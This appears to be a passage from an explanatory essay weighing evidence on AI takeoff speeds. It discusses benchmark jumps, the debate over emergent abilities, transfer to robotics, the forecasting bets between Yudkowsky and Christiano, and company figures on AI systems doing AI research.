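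FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, is another example. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% by June. Epoch corrected many of the problems in between, so the two scores are not from exactly the same test. The jump is also much smaller when other companies' models are included. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about 75%, so Fable 5 raised the record by 13 points. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98%, which leaves almost no room for further jumps on this test.

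The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, tracks the length of cyberattack tasks that AI systems can complete unaided. In 2026, two models exceeded the trend it had fitted to earlier models. This is the most worrying of these results because hacking ability matters in itself, unlike skill at puzzle games. But it could reflect a jump, a steeper trend, or an original trend line that was too low, and only results from later models can show which.

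### How steady improvement can look sudden

Shulman's point about error rates in long projects applies to tests too. In a hypothetical 50-step task where a single mistake ruins the attempt, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 0.5% of attempts (0.9 multiplied by itself 50 times). At 99% per step, it would finish about 60%. A test of the whole task would therefore show a rise of about 60 percentage points, even though accuracy on each step rose by only nine.

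More frequent testing makes the change look less sudden. If an AI starts with a 10% error rate on each step of a 50-step task, and any error makes the attempt fail, it will finish 0.5% of attempts. If the error rate then halves every year, it will finish 8%, 28%, 53% and 73% in the following years. The largest yearly gain is about 25 points.

The example assumes that mistakes are independent, but real ones often aren't. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models long, simple tasks along with a plan and all the knowledge they needed. The models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier ones, so accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this. Fixing such a problem would abruptly improve performance on long tasks while barely affecting short ones. But a model that detects and corrects its mistakes can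 complete long tasks with far less than 99% accuracy per step.

Epoch's index implies a similar effect. The statistical model behind it assumes that scores on a test follow an S-shaped curve as ability passes the test's difficulty. If each extra point of ability doubles the odds of a right answer, a ten-point gain raises a score from 1% to 91%. At 14 points a year, that gain takes less than nine months.

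Both sides of the takeoff debate can use this arithmetic. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates Yudkowsky's position with a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is constant, but people recognise this only later, once they find the right measure. Christiano would reply that researchers already look for such measures and have found several that rise steadily. Researchers still don't know which level on Epoch's index, if any, corresponds to an IQ of 200.

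### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have had a version of this argument about language models. In a 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3's scores on short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until the model had about 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Wei and colleagues found dozens of such cases.

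Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some digits right, scores rose smoothly with model size. The team also used a harsh scoring rule to make ordinary image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly.

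A jump that appears only under all-or-nothing scoring may still matter, because a bank that wants correct sums has no use for answers that are nearly right. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also reported in 2024 that on some tests models did no better than guessing until their training error fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

A 2025 study by Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggests that chance may also make gradual progress look like a jump. At each size, they trained many small networks on the same task and changed only the random numbers that training starts from. Some networks learned the task almost perfectly and others hardly at all. The share that learned it rose gradually with network size. Anyone who trained only one network of each size would have seen a jump, at a size that depended on luck.

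This finding supports gradual change in one sense, because the underlying probability changes smoothly. But a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can't repeat it fifty times to estimate that probability. It will see only one outcome, which may well be a surprise. Zhao's networks were tiny and their tasks artificial, so it's unclear how often this happens in commercial models.

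### Skill in fields without training

The AI counterpart of reaching the Moon untrained would be a model that does well in a field it was never trained for. Robotics is the best recent candidate. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2, which is mainly a model for text and code, controls physical robots much better than earlier versions, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. It scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. It also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

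Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only about two months earlier, so the result shows both transfer and an abrupt rise on one test. Other companies' models show the same kind of skill. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads a different robotics test with 79 points, against 75 for Fable 5.2.

It is hard to judge how far the skill has transferred. "Never explicitly trained" is Anthropic's description, and outsiders can't inspect the training data, which surely includes a lot of writing about robots and code for running them. The model may therefore have started with much more relevant knowledge than a forager who has never seen a machine.

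Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, tried to find tasks with no instructions to follow. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes asking Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console, which had no public instructions as far as he could tell. The model studied the keyboard's software, found a way to control the lights, and wrote six games that worked first time. This took general skill at reading and writing code, one of the skills developers train hardest. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI.

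Academic studies of transfer can control the training, though they use smaller models. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues looked at more than twenty models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had gained little in other fields. The team then trained one model on mathematics alone, in two ways. Rewarding it for correct answers also improved its results in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made those results worse. Natural selection also acts on results without providing solutions to imitate, so this finding modestly supports premise 4.

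Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues, also in 2025, trained models by reward in six fields. The models got better at mathematics, coding and science even when they were trained in another field. They got much better at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables only when they were trained in that same field. The first three fields are common in the text that models initially learn from, and the others are rare. Reward training in one field may therefore mostly bring out what a model already knows about another. That fits a model which picks up robotics after reading about it, but it's a weaker ability than the one Yudkowsky attributes to foragers.

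Fable 5.2's other scores are also very uneven. Mowshowitz reports that a team of 1,000 copies produced a complete, computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The same model scored 7.2% on a test of legal work, up from 6.4% for the best earlier Claude model. On a test of doctors' tasks, the score fell from 68% to 64%, which Anthropic attributed to noise. Ability clearly transfers between some fields, which supports the weak conclusion. But if a single general ability had suddenly jumped, the legal score should have risen more than it did.

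### What each side predicted

Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI did not develop as he expected. In his debate with Hanson, he had argued that a very rapid rise in ability would probably come from AI systems redesigning themselves. In 2021 he wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a design could produce systems that generalise, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was. But he also concluded that AI might somewhat exceed human ability without redesigning itself and stay near that level for a while before any explosive growth, which favours the case for gradual change.

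The record so far supports Hanson's doubt that one project would pull far ahead. In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored between 60 and 65 on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a smaller model, matched OpenAI's September flagship at about 15% of the cost per task, eleven weeks after the flagship's release.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), Shulman suggested a more specific test. He said Yudkowsky's picture would be right if one discovery, without more computing power, suddenly cut error rates on programming or university mathematics by much more than earlier discoveries had. Yudkowsky agreed that such a drop was much more likely on his own view than on Christiano's, but he did not predict one within three years.

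Reasoning models, which arrived almost exactly three years later, are the closest thing to such a discovery. They were much better at programming and mathematics, and progress has been faster since. But they also used far more computing power per answer, and by the calculation above they were only about a year ahead of the old trend. That is faster than the normal software progress Shulman described, but well short of his example of a drastic jump, which was ten years' progress in one year.

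Christiano has guessed that about a tenth of progress on problems people care about comes in big jumps, counting each doubling equally. This is close to AI Impacts' figure of 14% for large, robust jumps in the history of technology. He also put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also recorded their odds that by 2025 an AI would be good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky said at least 16% and Christiano said less than 8%. Christiano gave less than 4% to an AI solving the contest's hardest problem under the same conditions.

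In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the minimum for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked Google's answers, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which was also the hardest for the students.

Yudkowsky gave this outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so someone who had thought them equally reliable should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on questions of this kind. Both thought gold unlikely. The result is stronger evidence of fast progress than of a sudden jump, because Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of gold in 2024. Those systems took up to three days on a problem, whereas students get four and a half hours for three problems. The 2025 models kept to the students'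 time limit.

Rohin Shah pointed out in the same 2021 discussions that bets like this may never settle the main dispute. Yudkowsky and Christiano expect much the same things until AI acquires the ability that, on Yudkowsky's view, makes its impact jump. A smooth record up to November 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against a later jump. The evidence would be stronger if Yudkowsky had said in advance at what level the jump should come.

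### AI that does AI research

AI systems that do AI research could be a counterpart to cumulative culture, since each generation of models could produce better code, training data and designs for the next. Christiano expects the process to begin gradually, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

The main measurements come from the companies themselves, which have commercial reasons to look advanced. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model that OpenAI rated "high" for AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's rules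 defined "high" as an effect comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months may have only a small effect on the pace of research, even though it sounds like a jump. If AI did its 26% of the work instantly, research would still go only about 35% faster, because the other 74% would take as long as before. Scores on Epoch's index would then rise by 19 points a year instead of 14, or by less if people still had to supervise and check the AI's work. The scores from late 2026 are a few points above the trend line, which is compatible with a speed-up of this size or with none.

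Self-reports about productivity can be badly wrong. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

Outside tests of research work show weaker performance than the companies' figures do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff, who study AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index. High test scores evidently don't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

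Large groups of AI systems can already divide up a big project, much as the Apollo contractors did. An Anthropic engineer gave Fable 5.2 an empty folder and asked for an operating system. According to Anthropic, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days, and the result starts up on a laptop, with its own windows, installer and network drivers. Software suits this approach because the copies can test each part as they go. They could also draw on a long written history of operating systems, so the project is stronger evidence that AI can organise work on a large scale than that it can discover something new.

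Cumulative culture also depends on learning from experience and retaining what was learned. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test of whether AI systems get better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly, and the first results suggest they struggle to improve. Retraining can partly make up for this, but then progress depends on how often developers train a new model.

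OpenAI's 2025 rules also describe a "critical" level of self-improvement. One sign of it would be AI making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. That pace would be roughly 70 points a year on Epoch's index. Reaching it would be a far bigger change of slope than the one in 2024, and scores up to November 2026 rose much more slowly than that.
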